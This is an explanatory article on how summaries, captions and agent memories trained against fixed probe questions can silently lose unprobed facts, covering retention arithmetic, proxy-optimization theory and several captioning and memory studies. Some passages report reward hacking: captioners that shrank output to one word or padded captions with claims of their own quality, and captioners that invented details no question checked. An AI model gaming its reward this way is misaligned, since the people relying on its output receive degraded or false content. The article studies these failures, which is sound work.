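# Detecting what question-optimized summaries and notes leave out

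## How a note can pass every question and still lose content

Many texts stand in for something longer or more detailed. A doctor condenses a consultation into a clinical note, a captioning program reduces a photograph to two sentences, and an AI agent (a language model that works through a long task by calling tools) replaces its long history with a summary. The agent needs to do this because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Here, the *source* is the full material, and the *note* is the shorter text that stands in for it.

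One common way to judge a note is to prepare questions about its source, known as *probes*, and have a reader answer them from the note alone. The share of right answers is the *probe score*. A machine can do all of this thousands of times a day, so it is tempting to use the score to improve notes as well as to grade them. But a writer who is trying to raise the score has no reason to keep anything the probes don't ask about, so the note can lose those facts while its score stays at 100%.

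### The scoring loop

The procedure runs as follows.

1. A *question generator* (a person, a model or a fixed procedure) goes through the source and produces probes with their right answers.
2. A writer, usually a language model, turns the source into a note under some limit on length.
3. A *reader model* receives the note and the probes, without the source, and answers.
4. A program compares these answers with the right ones and computes the probe score.
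5. The score feeds back. The writer revises the note, or a program picks the best of several candidates, or a training algorithm adjusts the writer so that high-scoring notes become more likely. Then the loop returns to step 2.

A note that has been through this loop is *probe-optimized*. The loop uses the source only in steps 1 and 2. From step 3 onward, the only standard is the list of right answers, so *unprobed content*, meaning facts in the source that no probe covers, does not affect the score.

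Arumae and Liu (2018), in *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards*, built an early version of the loop for CNN news articles. Each article came with a few highlight sentences by a human writer. Their program blanked out one word per highlight, either a name or the sentence's root word (often its main verb), to make fill-in-the-blank questions. The summarizer picked words from the article, a small neural network tried to fill the blanks from those words, and the reward grew with the probability that the network gave to the right answers. Other terms in the reward held the summary to about 40% of the input and favoured unbroken runs of words, as well as word pairs that also occur in the highlights. Arumae and Liu noticed that the summary will leave out a highlight's content if the highlight yields no question, so they drew at least one question from every highlight.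 This protects the content of the highlights, but they average only 3.54 sentences, compared with 29.8 for the articles.

### Reasonable exclusion and silent omission

Most of the other 26 sentences were probably worth cutting. A note has to omit something, and someone who writes for a stated use may rightly leave out what that use does not need.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) gives an exact form of this idea for agents with limited memory. For a fixed query, let Δ(h, a) be how much worse action a does than the best action available to someone who knows the full history h. The agent can store a group of histories as the same memory, at a loss of at most ε, exactly when some single action has Δ(h, a) ≤ ε for every history in the group. It can then safely forget what distinguishes those histories, but only for that query. For example, an assistant that only books train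 seats can treat a user with a nut allergy and a user without one as the same, but this becomes dangerous if the assistant also orders lunch.

A *silent omission* is a loss that shows in neither the note's text nor its probe score. The fact is missing because no probe tested for it, but a reader of the note can't distinguish this from a deliberate exclusion. Leaving out unprobed facts would be reasonable if the probes covered every use the note will have, but people can seldom list all those uses when the note is written. *KVMem* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents, where a value in a tool's output, or a constraint the user mentioned once, can look unimportant when the agent shortens its history and turn out to be critical later.

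### The arithmetic of retention

*Retention* is the share of a stated set of source facts that a reader can still find in the note. Let p be the share of the source's facts that the probes cover, S the retention of those probed facts, U the retention of the unprobed ones, and R the retention of all facts together. Then

R = pS + (1 − p)U.

This is a weighted average and holds by definition. If the reader model gets a question right exactly when the note contains the fact, the probe score equals S and contains no information about U. A reader that guesses well breaks this assumption.

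Suppose a source contains 100 equally long facts, the questions test 20 of them, and a note has room for 30. A writer who picks facts at random keeps, on average, 6 of the tested facts and 24 of the others. A writer who optimizes for the questions includes all 20 tested facts, which leaves room for only 10 others. If a length penalty is then added, the writer deletes those 10 as well, because they don't raise the score.

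| Stage | Probed facts kept (of 20) | Unprobed facts kept (of 80) | S | U | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 6 | 24 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After optimization | 20 | 10 | 100% | 12.5% | 30% |
| After a brevity penalty | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The first step more than triples the score without changing how much of the source the note holds. The second step removes a third of the note's content, but the score stays the same. Someone who tracks only the score and the length would conclude that the note first got much better and then got shorter without getting worse.

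The identity also implies that a perfect score (S = 100%) establishes only that R is at least p. With 20 probes, that minimum is 20% for a record of 100 facts and 1% for a record of 2,000.

According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), summarization discards specific numbers, edge cases and exceptions to rules first and keeps the broad pattern. For example, a summary might keep the fact that the cancer drug erlotinib works against several related enzymes but lose the measured values that distinguish them. The ten facts behind a U of 12.5% can therefore all be generalities.

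### What drives the loss and what softens it

The length limit alone causes some loss. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes an agent that records coin tosses in a summary of fixed size. With enough tosses, the record no longer fits, and the agent must eventually fail to report the outcome of some particular toss when asked. But the length limit removes probed and unprobed facts alike, as in the first row of the table. S and U diverge only when the set of probes is fixed and the optimizer is strong enough to exploit it.

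Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy objective that includes only J < L of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but a resource constraint makes the attributes compete. They proved that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to increase an included attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final. If we treat the note's length as the resource and the unprobed facts as the omitted attributes, U goes to zero.

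The paper's model does not fit this case exactly. Its proxy can always gain from more of a mentioned attribute, whereas a probe score stops at 100%. In the second row of the table, the note already holds every probed fact, so further swaps gain nothing and ten unprobed facts survive in the remaining space. The brevity penalty restores the pressure to drop them because each deletion improves the score. A hard length limit with room to spare therefore puts less pressure on unprobed facts than a reward for every word saved. The paper's second theorem, that optimization can leave the person arbitrarily badly off, also does not carry over directly, because it needs attributes that can fall very low and retention cannot fall below zero.

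*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neth found the result insightful but objected that it considers only proxies that ignore some attributes altogether. A proxy can also respond to every attribute in a simplified way. A list of questions about particular facts is the kind of proxy the theorem covers, while an instruction to rate how completely a note covers its source is closer to the kind Neth described. Making a proxy depend on every attribute doesn't fully solve the problem, because Cross and colleagues find a condition under which catastrophic proxies exist even among these. They favour limiting the optimization itself, for instance with a quantilizer, which picks from the top fraction of options instead of always taking the best one. For notes, that could mean drawing one from the best-scoring tenth of the candidates.

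Ordinary prose protects some unprobed facts because they share sentences with probed ones. Suppose that ten of the 20 probed facts each share a sentence with one unprobed fact, and that the writer copies sentences whole. Even under the brevity penalty, the writer cannot drop those ten unprobed facts without also dropping probed ones, so U stays at 12.5% and R at 30%. A writer that paraphrases can drop the unprobed facts and keep the probed ones, and modern language models paraphrase easily.

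Fresh probes help more. If somebody draws 20 facts at random from the 100 for each round of scoring, the expected score equals R whatever the note contains. A note with room for 30 facts then has an expected score of at most 30%, and deleting any fact lowers that score by one point, whereas with fixed probes, deleting an unprobed fact didn't change the score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a related result: a person who revises the proxy at intervals, based on the current state of the resources, can gain from the robot even under adversarial assumptions. The equivalent here is to write new probes about whatever the present note lacks. The results still depend on the question generator, because if it never produces questions about dosages, running it again won't fix that. Adding more questions may not help either. Arumae and Liu tried between one and five questions per article and saw hardly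 any change in how closely the summaries matched the highlights, which they thought might be because their texts were so short.

The best evidence that optimization need not strip content from a note comes from a system with a broad criterion. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a model that learned to summarize a stretch of reasoning. The reward was high when a solver wrote much the same continuation from the summary as from the full text, with a penalty for length. The trained model kept a larger fraction of the source's items than the untrained one, and staying within the length budget did not fully explain the improvement. A continuation can draw on almost anything in the reasoning before it, so there was much less untested content that training could discard.

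### Why rereading the note does not reveal the loss

Rereading the last note in the table shows twenty accurate facts in good order, but not whether the source held twenty facts or a hundred. Chai and colleagues give the general argument. Write C(H) for the note made from a history H. Because C discards information, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can produce the same note, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂). A reader who has only the note cannot recover anything on which the two histories differ, however carefully or skillfully they read.

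Rereading a note can reveal faults such as contradictions or a garbled date, but it reveals an omission only if the note contains some sign of it, such as a remark that the writer left out the dosages. Optimizing the note for a set of questions tends to remove these signs too, because such a remark adds words without answering any of the questions.

Running the same probes again only reproduces S. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) criticizes accuracy on an agent's final task for the same reason. That measure averages over the lost information without locating it, so it cannot show which future query will fail. The paper proposes testing recall on held-out facts from the history and comparing the result with the method's own prediction of what it kept. Both parts of that test need access to the history. A check for missing content has to use something other than the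 note and the old probes.

### What theory can guarantee about preserved information

*Compaction* is the usual name for the step in which an agent replaces its long history with a shorter summary. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) ask how long such a summary must be to answer a given set of queries. They model this as a game in which an adversary fixes the source, a set of items, and a condenser turns the items into a message of at most B bits. Only after that does a query arrive, and an interpreter must answer it from the message alone. The condenser corresponds to the writer in the scoring loop, and the interpreter corresponds to the reader model.

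The main theorem equates the smallest workable B, at a chosen error rate, with one-way communication complexity. In that setting, Alice holds the source, Bob holds the query, and the complexity is the fewest bits Alice must send for Bob to answer within the allowed error. The proof is short because a compaction method and a protocol between Alice and Bob are the same pair of functions under different names. Theorists have already worked out this complexity for many kinds of query, so their results also apply to compaction.

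The theorem has two forms, which differ much as a good probe score differs from a guarantee. In the first, the source and query come from a known distribution, and the error is averaged over that distribution. In the second, an adversary who has not seen the note may pick any source and any query, and the error must stay low for every pair. The second form needs at least as many bits as the first. Tirmazi and colleagues warn that a method designed for a known distribution can do well on average and still fail on an input that the distribution rarely produces. A fixed probe set is the extreme case because it gives unprobed facts no weight, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the note kept them.

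The stronger guarantee can take as much space as keeping the source. Suppose an agent records the N software packages on which a project depends, each identified by a string of m bits, and a user may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of vulnerable packages. The list could consist of any single package, so the note must determine exactly which packages were recorded. When the possible packages far outnumber the recorded ones, that takes on the order of N × m bits, which is no better than storing the identifiers themselves. Free-form writing sometimes takes less space than keeping or dropping whole facts, as in the 100-fact example. Tirmazi and colleagues construct a query for which a free-form message needs n bits, while any method that retains a subset of the original items needs n log₂ n bits.

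Colaco and Lahjouji derive a cruder bound that applies to any kind of memory. If a memory of B bits holds less than a question requires, the chance of a wrong answer is at least

(H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log |𝒴|,

where H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer Y, in bits, once the question Q is known, and |𝒴| is the number of possible answers. They put the price of not knowing the question in advance at roughly H(Q), the uncertainty about which question will come. A writer who knows the probes escapes that price and can spend the whole note on them, which is why a probe-optimized note can score so much better than an honest general summary of the same length.

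A guarantee about a note can also ignore content outside the target it is defined for. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, study a summarizer that updates a note of limited size step by step, and they bound how much an agent loses by acting on the note instead of the full history. The bound depends on the information about a target Y, such as the answers to questions at the end of a scientific paper, that the history contains and the note lacks. Leaving out information unrelated to Y does not affect the bound. They also argue that training for Y alone encourages fabrication, since invented text can predict Y just as well as text drawn from the source, and they add a reward that ties each new summary to the previous one and the latest input.

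All these results concern information, and a language model may not write a short note that preserves the answers even when one is possible. Tirmazi and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's compaction service with the model Claude Opus 4.8. They placed 15,000 web addresses in the context, about 500,000 tokens of text, and told the model that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. The summaries came to about 14 kilobits. In three runs of 200 such questions, half of them about listed addresses, the model was wrong 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a simple data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, would be wrong on about a third of the questions at the same size. When the full list stayed in context, the error was 2%, so the compaction caused the failure.

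Probes detected this loss at once, and the model wrote in the summaries themselves that it could not store the set and described the set's general character. The result bears on the other half of the identity because it shows that telling a model which questions will come does not guarantee a high S. But Tirmazi and colleagues call the test a snapshot of one service on one workload, and a list of arbitrary addresses is among the hardest kinds of text to summarize.

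Their theorem covers a single compaction, which they describe as the best case for the agent because later rounds can only discard more. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes compaction errors as silent, compounding and beyond recovery once the original history is gone. Colaco and Lahjouji tested this in a small experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that read a long document in pieces and then had to recall twelve facts. When each new summary overwrote the memory, the model recalled between 33% and 56% of them. When the pieces stayed in an archive and the system fetched the relevant one for each question, recall was about 95%. The gap is large, but the experiment is too small to establish how fast such errors grow. An archive helps with questions that somebody thinks to ask, but an agent that has forgotten an instruction never to delete files has no reason to look it up.

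## Summaries, captions and memories trained on question-answering rewards

The writer in the 100-fact example knew which 20 facts the questions would test. Researchers usually use questions only to train summarizers and captioning models, so the finished model writes notes on new sources without seeing any questions. It can't pick out exactly the facts that someone will ask about, but it can learn what kinds of fact the question generator tends to ask about. It may then leave out whole kinds that the generator rarely asks about, such as dates or small print.

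### Questions cut from human abstracts

Arumae and Liu's 2018 summarizer already worked this way. One of their example articles reports that the first doses of an Ebola vaccine are on a flight to West Africa. The matching highlight reads "The first vials of an Ebola vaccine should land in Liberia Friday", and blanking out "Ebola", "land" and "Liberia" in turn gives three possible questions. The article also mentions a second vaccine, from Merck and NewLink, but answering these questions doesn't require that fact. Including it therefore earns no question reward unless another highlight mentions it.

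Their results suggest that a highlight can stay in the summary even without a question about it, though they had warned that it would drop out. Training with one question per article left most highlights without a question, but the resulting summaries matched the full set of highlights about as well as those trained with five questions (11.2 against 10.8 on a measure of shared word pairs). This is probably because the reward had a separate term for shared word pairs that covered all the highlights. That term did not cover facts missing from the highlights. The program also read at most 100 words of each article, so its summaries could not include facts found only in the rest, whatever the questions were.

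Arumae and Liu (2019), in *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards*, extended the method to 400 words of article text, up to ten questions and summaries of about 60 words. They also checked how much the reader model depended on the text it received. When the blank was a sentence's root word, the reader got 34.9% of the questions right with no text and 35.7% with the full article, so a model that guesses well can get most of the score on these questions from an empty note. Questions about names depended far more on the text, with the reader getting 15.8% right with no text and 46.3% with the full article.

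To avoid overfitting, the program discarded answers that appeared fewer than five times in the dataset. Even in the questions about names, a rare name could therefore appear in the wording but never as the answer, although a news story often depends on a name that few other stories mention.

The 2019 paper also tested the summaries on people. Crowd workers saw 80 articles, split evenly among four kinds of summary, and filled in three blanks per article. They got 62.3% right with the question-trained summaries, 53.7% with summaries from the same system before question training, and 87.3% with the human abstracts. Question training improved the scores, but the workers' questions, like the training questions, came from human abstracts. The workers also had the full article in front of them, with the extracted words in bold, so the test measured how well the highlighting helped them find answers.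 They gave the question-trained summaries and a rival system's summaries the same informativeness rating, 2.14 out of 5, although they had answered only 52.3% of the questions correctly with the rival's. Neither paper measured what happened to content outside the abstracts.

### Higher scores and worse summaries

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, masked names in the article itself, so questions no longer depended on abstracts and could concern any name in the article, including those an editor would have left out. They compared this kind of reward with ROUGE-L, a standard measure based on the longest sequence of words a summary shares with a human one. They trained several versions of one base model and had three English speakers rate the summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10. Relevance here means how well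 a summary captures the article's important parts.

| Added reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| ROUGE-L and two question scores, weighted equally | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| The same three, with weights fitted to human ratings | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
| Fitted weights, plus questions on the test articles | 37.96 | 6.89 | 6.80 |

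The version trained on ROUGE-L got the best ROUGE-L score and the worst ratings. Its summaries often began sensibly and then drifted into meaningless text. Scialom and colleagues were writing about this version when they remarked that a higher reward does not necessarily mean a better summary. Their remark is therefore not evidence against question rewards, which raised relevance in every version that used them.

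The two versions that mixed the same three scores in different proportions had almost identical totals when measured with the fitted weights, 136.43 and 136.4, but their readability differed by a full point. Scialom and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of ROUGE-L in the equal mix. Whatever the cause, the combined score did not distinguish between summaries that readers found clearly different.

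The last row of the table supports question training. In that version, half the training data was the articles whose summaries the raters would later judge, with questions but without human abstracts. This comes close to optimizing a note against questions about its own source, and it produced the highest relevance of all the trained versions. Facts that no question covered can raise a relevance rating. But the rating is one number for a whole summary, so it can't show which facts are missing, and facts that the raters thought unimportant may not affect it.

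### CapRL: one hidden question can improve the whole caption

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends question-answering rewards to image captioning. It trains a captioning model with 3 billion parameters on the principle that a good caption lets a model that can't see the image answer questions about it.

A much larger vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes five multiple-choice questions per image. A small vision model then answers each question four times with the image and four times without it. Xing and colleagues keep the questions that it usually gets right with the image and usually gets wrong without it, which removes those answerable from common knowledge. About 75,000 images remain. The filter probably also removes questions about details the small model can't make out, such as the text on a blurred label or the number of people in a crowd, so the captioner gets no reward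 for including them.

During training, the captioner writes several captions for each image. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reads each caption and answers N questions drawn from those available for the image, with the answer options in a new random order each time. The reward for a caption c is the average

R(c) = (1/N) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N),

where each r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With four draws and three right answers, the reward is 0.75. The training algorithm compares each caption with the others for the same image and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

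To test the result, Xing and colleagues used questions from eleven existing benchmarks. A text-only model again answered from the captions alone. Its average score rose from 39.9 with the untrained captioner to 48.3 after training, the same as with captions by the 72-billion-parameter model. The score rose from 40.2 to 64.8 on questions about infographics, but only from 22.6 to 23.4 on a set of visual mathematics problems.

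The benchmark questions were not used in training, so these results give some evidence about facts that the training questions missed. They are not fully independent of training, though, because the format is the same and the model that answers is a fine-tuned version of the one that gave the rewards. Xing and colleagues removed images that resembled benchmark images from a later collection of five million, but they describe no such step for the 75,000 training images.

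CapRL's most surprising experiment reduced the questions to one per image. With 20,000 images, this raised the average on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions per image raised it only slightly more, to 48.5. The captioner isn't shown the question, so a single fixed question can protect more than the one fact that the arithmetic of the 100-fact example would suggest. The question could be about the colour of a frisbee or the number on a shirt, so the best policy is to describe both. CapRL's reward also doesn't penalize extra words, so including a detail that might be useful doesn't lower the reward.

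Xing and colleagues also tried rewards without questions, in which a model judged the caption as a whole and could, in principle, consider every fact in the image. One judge model gave higher scores to short captions, and the captioner's output shrank to the single word ":description". Another gave higher scores to long captions, and the captioner filled its text with irrelevant material, including repeated claims that the caption was of high quality. The benchmark averages were 38.4 and 42.5 respectively, both well below CapRL's 48.3. Questions with definite answers were harder to exploit. A broad criterion therefore protects content that questions would miss only if the judge applies it well.

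A less direct test supports the same conclusion. Xing and colleagues trained new vision models on CapRL captions and compared them with models trained on an existing set of captions for the same images. The average score over twelve benchmarks was 59.9 with the CapRL captions and 57.1 with the existing ones. A model can learn from anything in a caption, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from the kinds of facts the questions covered. However, the study has no list of what each image shows, so the facts missing from the captions can't be counted.

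### CapRL++: longer captions and questions about time

Captions grow longer during training if the reward doesn't penalize length, because a longer caption is more likely to contain the answer to whatever question is asked. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) found this when they extended the method to video in *CapRL++*. Much of the added text was redundant, and more than 30% of the outputs were cut off at the length limit.

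They therefore added a length reward. It is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), then falls linearly to 0 at 3,072 tokens. Below 2,048 tokens, deleting a fact doesn't raise this reward, so there is little pressure to drop facts that the training questions don't cover. Captions from models trained with the length reward did about as well on several video benchmarks as the longer captions. That comparison doesn't show whether the shorter captions lost only repetition or also facts that the benchmarks don't test.

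Yang and colleagues went further than the first CapRL paper in measuring coverage. On HAT, an image captioning benchmark that scores captions by automated judging and matching, coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 after training, above the 72-billion-parameter model's 69.7. They also compared video captions with detailed reference descriptions. On one benchmark's object descriptions, the captions recovered 54.8% of the reference content after training, up from 29.9%, but the share of the captions' statements that matched the reference fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop partly to errors that come with longer text and partly to true details that the references lack.

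These are the best measurements of unprobed content for any of the caption systems here, since a reference description can include things that no training question asked about. They show a large gain, although the captions still missed more than 45% of the reference's object content. A second video benchmark, Dream-1K, is weaker evidence because Yang and colleagues had Gemini-3-Flash write denser references for it, and it was also one of the two models that wrote the training questions. Details that this model tends to overlook would be missing from both the references and the questions.

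Yang and colleagues' experiments with different training material come close to testing whether the type of question determines the type of content. Questions about a still image can't cover when something happened, but for the videos the team deliberately included questions about the timing and order of events. They then trained one model in several ways and scored its captions on image questions and on QVHighlights and ActivityNet, two video benchmarks that test when events occur.

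| Training | Image questions (average) | QVHighlights | ActivityNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 7.4 | 8.9 |
| Images only | 49.3 | 8.9 | 10.3 |
| Videos only | 49.3 | 13.3 | 14.1 |
| Images, then videos | 50.3 | 14.2 | 15.6 |

Image training improved answers about timing by about 1.5 points, while video training improved them by more than 5. Yang and colleagues credit the questions about time, because captions without timestamps lost reward in video training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those questions, since the image-trained model also saw no videos and the video training added a small reward for well-formed timestamps. The result is consistent with content improving mainly in the areas the questions cover. But content the questions didn't cover improved less without getting worse, whereas the 100-fact example predicted that it would disappear. The generous length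 limit probably explains much of that difference, since a caption of up to 2,048 tokens seldom has to omit one fact to include another.

### CCCaption: rewarding completeness

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CCCaption*, argue that CapRL's questions leave gaps because they come from a single model. They want captions to be both complete and correct, and they define the two precisely. If B_x is the set of facts in the image and B_y the set of facts stated in the caption, then

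completeness = |B_x ∩ B_y| / |B_x| and correctness = |B_x ∩ B_y| / |B_y|.

Completeness is the same quantity as R in the retention identity, the share of all the source's facts that the note keeps. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every fact in an image, so they use questions as a stand-in for B_x. Their completeness reward is therefore still a probe score, but they changed the coverage of the probes, p in the identity, by having four different vision models write questions and by filtering for diversity. The resulting set has 44,000 images with an average of ten questions each.

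The diversity filter can reject varied questions and accept repetitive ones. It represents each question as a vector, computes the similarity of every pair and measures diversity as the variance of those similarities, with a threshold of 0.1. Ten questions on ten unrelated subjects would have similarities near zero, so the variance would also be near zero and the set would fail. Five copies each of two unrelated questions would have a variance of about 0.25 and pass. The models write their questions in batches without overlap, which limits such repetition, but a high variance doesn't show that the questions cover the image.

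Tang and colleagues tested their questions by training the same 2-billion-parameter model on different sets. Its average score on four benchmarks was 43.25 without training, 44.07 after training on questions from a single model, and 45.94 after training on the full new set. With only 8,000 images from the new set, the average was 44.30, which is 0.23 points above the single-model result. Most of the advantage appeared only as the set grew, so the benefit of using four question writers could be small.

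Captioners trained this way may also invent details, a danger the 100-fact example leaves out because its note could only omit facts. When Tang and colleagues tracked training, the reward kept rising while the correctness of the captions dropped in the later stages. They conclude that the captioner learned to answer the questions while inventing details that no question checked. On their measure of correctness, CapRL's captions scored 66.91, compared with 67.77 for the model it started from. Yang and colleagues, using a different measure, found that factual accuracy rose from 79.3 to 80.5. The two differences are small and in opposite directions, so the evidence on how much CapRL itself invents is mixed.

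To discourage captioners from inventing details, Tang and colleagues split each caption into up to five statements and had a vision model rate each one against the image. They then trained versions with one reward at a time and tested them on OCRBench, which asks about text in images. Training with this correctness reward alone lowered the score from 50.16 to 40.45. This may be because a captioner rewarded only for true statements does best by skipping text it might misread. Training with the completeness reward alone lowered the score to 47.90, although that captioner's score on charts rose from 71.00 to 74.56. With both rewards, the OCRBench score rose to 55.34.

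The drop to 47.90 is the clearest sign of lost content in any of these caption studies. Training on questions made the captions worse at answering another set of questions, and the training reward did not reflect the decline. But this is one benchmark and one training run, and the lower score could reflect misread text as well as omitted text. The weight of each reward in the combined version is also unclear. The printed formula gives completeness a weight of only 0.05, but the reason given, that hallucinations are rare, would make more sense for correctness. As in the CapRL papers, the tests use held-out questions and hallucination checks, but no independent list of the facts in each image.

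### A user profile written to predict clicks

A reward can also come from a single prediction. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model at LinkedIn to write a short text summarizing a member's data, including their profile, professional content, search queries and job-search activity. Other programs then use the text to recommend jobs.

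In the simpler version of the training, a larger model reads the text together with a job posting and predicts whether the member will apply. The member's actual behaviour supplies the right answer. If y is 1 when the member applied and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = (2y − 1) × (log p(yes) − log p(no)).

Suppose the larger model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%. The reward is then about 1.4 if the member applied and −1.4 if not. In effect, the reward tests the note with the same question every time, changing only the job.

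Without a length limit, the texts grew rapidly, as CapRL's captions did. Arora and colleagues describe this growth as a form of reward hacking. Asking for brevity in the prompt slowed it, and a penalty that increased with the square of the excess length stopped it at around 150 tokens. That is less than a tenth of the length CapRL++ allows for a caption, and the text has to cover several sources, so including one fact leaves less room for others.

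A fact is worth including in those 150 tokens only if it changes the prediction. If recent searches and applications predict the next application better than the rest of the profile does, the best-scoring text will mostly describe that activity. That may be right for recommending jobs, but someone who later used the same text to find a member who speaks Portuguese could miss the right person without knowing that the profile had mentioned the language.

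A second version of the reward fails in a more specific case, when the member skips every job on a list. The larger model ranks several jobs at once, and the reward is the quality of the ranking multiplied by the entropy of the member's actions, a measure of how varied they were. If the member skipped all the jobs, the entropy is zero and so is the reward, whatever the text contains. Arora and colleagues introduced this weighting because lists with varied actions teach the model more, and it sped up training considerably. But if a member skips all ten jobs on a list of jobs abroad, the writer gets no reward from that list for recording that the member won't move.

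The study evaluates the texts by how well other programs rank jobs using them and by a language model's ratings. Ranking results can't show that a fact is missing if the fact doesn't affect the ranking. A judge that compares the text with the original records could notice the omission, but only if it is instructed to look for missing facts.

### Rewards that go beyond the questions

An agent that keeps a memory faces the problem over a longer period, since it must decide what to store long before anyone asks about it. Mem-alpha, a method for training agents to manage their own memory, uses later questions as the main reward. If the agent can answer them from its memory, training makes the decisions that stored the information more likely. A fact that no later question needs would earn nothing under this reward, so Mem-alpha adds a separate reward for the memory's content, which can credit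 an entry before any question calls for it. How well such a reward protects facts that no question tests depends on what the judge scoring the memory sees. A judge that reads only the memory can reject a garbled entry, but it would also need the original material to notice a missing one.

The summarizer from the previous section that learned from a solver's continuations uses no questions. Its reward doesn't measure the quality of the summary itself, yet its summaries improved and kept a larger share of the source items. That share measures retention directly, and most of the question-trained systems lack such a measurement.

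The result shows that training a writer for usefulness can improve a note well beyond what the reward measures. This fits the finding that one hidden question per image was enough to improve CapRL's captions, because in both cases the writer can't predict which details will matter and does best to keep many of them. But a medical record or user profile doesn't have an obvious next step the way a piece of reasoning does. A detail such as an old allergy may be irrelevant for the next month and still be essential a year later, so a reward based on what comes next would give the writer little reward for keeping it.

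## Testing a note with questions from a different source

If the questions used to produce a note favour some kinds of fact, a tester can look for what the note lost by asking *held-out questions*, which are questions about the source that played no part in writing, selecting or training the note. The caption studies already used some. For example, CCCaption's completeness reward lowered the captioner's score on a benchmark about text in images, a loss that its training reward had not revealed. But a held-out set can miss a loss completely if none of its questions cover the affected facts.

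### Which questions register the loss

In the 100-fact example, questions drawn evenly from all the facts estimate R, the retention of all facts together. R stayed at 30% when the writer dropped 14 of the note's 24 unprobed facts to fit in all 20 probed ones, so a tester using these questions would conclude that optimization did no harm. The score falls to 20% after the brevity penalty, but only because the note got shorter, and a note of 20 randomly picked facts would score the same. In this example, evenly drawn questions cannot distinguish an optimized note from an unoptimized one of the same length.

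Questions about the 80 unprobed facts estimate U, which falls from 30% to 12.5% at the first step and to 0 at the second. Held-out questions should therefore cover what the old questions left out, and their score should be reported separately. Averaging it with the old score would hide this fall, as the evenly drawn set does.

A tester who knows p, the share of facts that the old questions cover, can also work out U from an evenly drawn set by rearranging the retention identity:

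U = (R − pS) / (1 − p) = (0.30 − 0.20 × 1) / 0.80 = 12.5%.

In practice, p is usually a guess. The question set also has to be large enough to show a difference between the notes. On 20 questions about unprobed facts, a reader would get six right on average from the unoptimized note and two or three from the optimized one, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

### A memory written for predicted questions

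The most detailed test of this kind concerns the memory of a chat assistant. Yu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *WhenLoss*, propose a method called Expected Predictive Compression (EPC), which uses questions while it writes the memory. A language model, GPT-5.2, reads one session of a long conversation and writes five questions that the user might ask about it later. It then finds the smallest piece of evidence that answers each question. A program merges overlapping pieces and gives each piece e the value

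u(e) = coverage(e) + 0.5 × specificity(e) − 0.3 × redundancy(e).

Coverage counts how many of the generated questions the piece supports. Specificity rewards names, dates and numbers, and redundancy penalizes overlap with pieces already in the memory. The program adds the most valuable piece, recalculates and repeats until the space runs out. Each entry in the memory contains a question, its evidence and where that evidence appears in the conversation.

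This is close to the writer in the 100-fact example, because a fact that supports none of the generated questions can enter the memory only as part of the evidence for something else. However, EPC writes each memory once, and no training algorithm raises the score afterwards.

Yu and colleagues tested the memories on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. The conversations average 121,000 tokens over about 50 sessions, and the memory could hold 5,000 tokens, or roughly 100 per session. EPC doesn't see the benchmark's questions. For each question, LongMemEval also marks the turns of the conversation that contain the evidence, which made it possible to give the same reader model four different inputs:

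- **Truncated context:** the most recent 32,000 tokens of the conversation.
- **Oracle evidence:** only the marked turns.
- **Complete memory:** everything the writer stored.
- **Retrieved memory:** only the entries that a search program picks from the memory for this question.

An assistant that can't name a restaurant the user liked in April may have dropped the name from its memory, or its search may have missed the entry. A test of the whole system can't distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues define the *write-side gap* as the score with oracle evidence minus the score with the complete memory, and the *retrieval-side gap* as the score with the complete memory minus the score with the retrieved part. Only the write-side gap concerns omission. As a check, they randomly deleted a quarter or half of a memory's entries, and the write-side gap was the one that changed. They treat the write-side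 gap as an upper bound on the information lost, since it may also include errors a reader makes because of the memory's format.

On average, three reader models scored 0.53 with oracle evidence and 0.18 with the truncated context. With the complete memory, they scored 0.49 for EPC and 0.44 for a plain summary by the same model at the same length, so the write-side gaps were 0.04 and 0.09 below the oracle score. They scored between 0.22 and 0.43 with five other memory systems. When they saw only the retrieved entries, they scored 0.42 with EPC and 0.38 with the plain summary.

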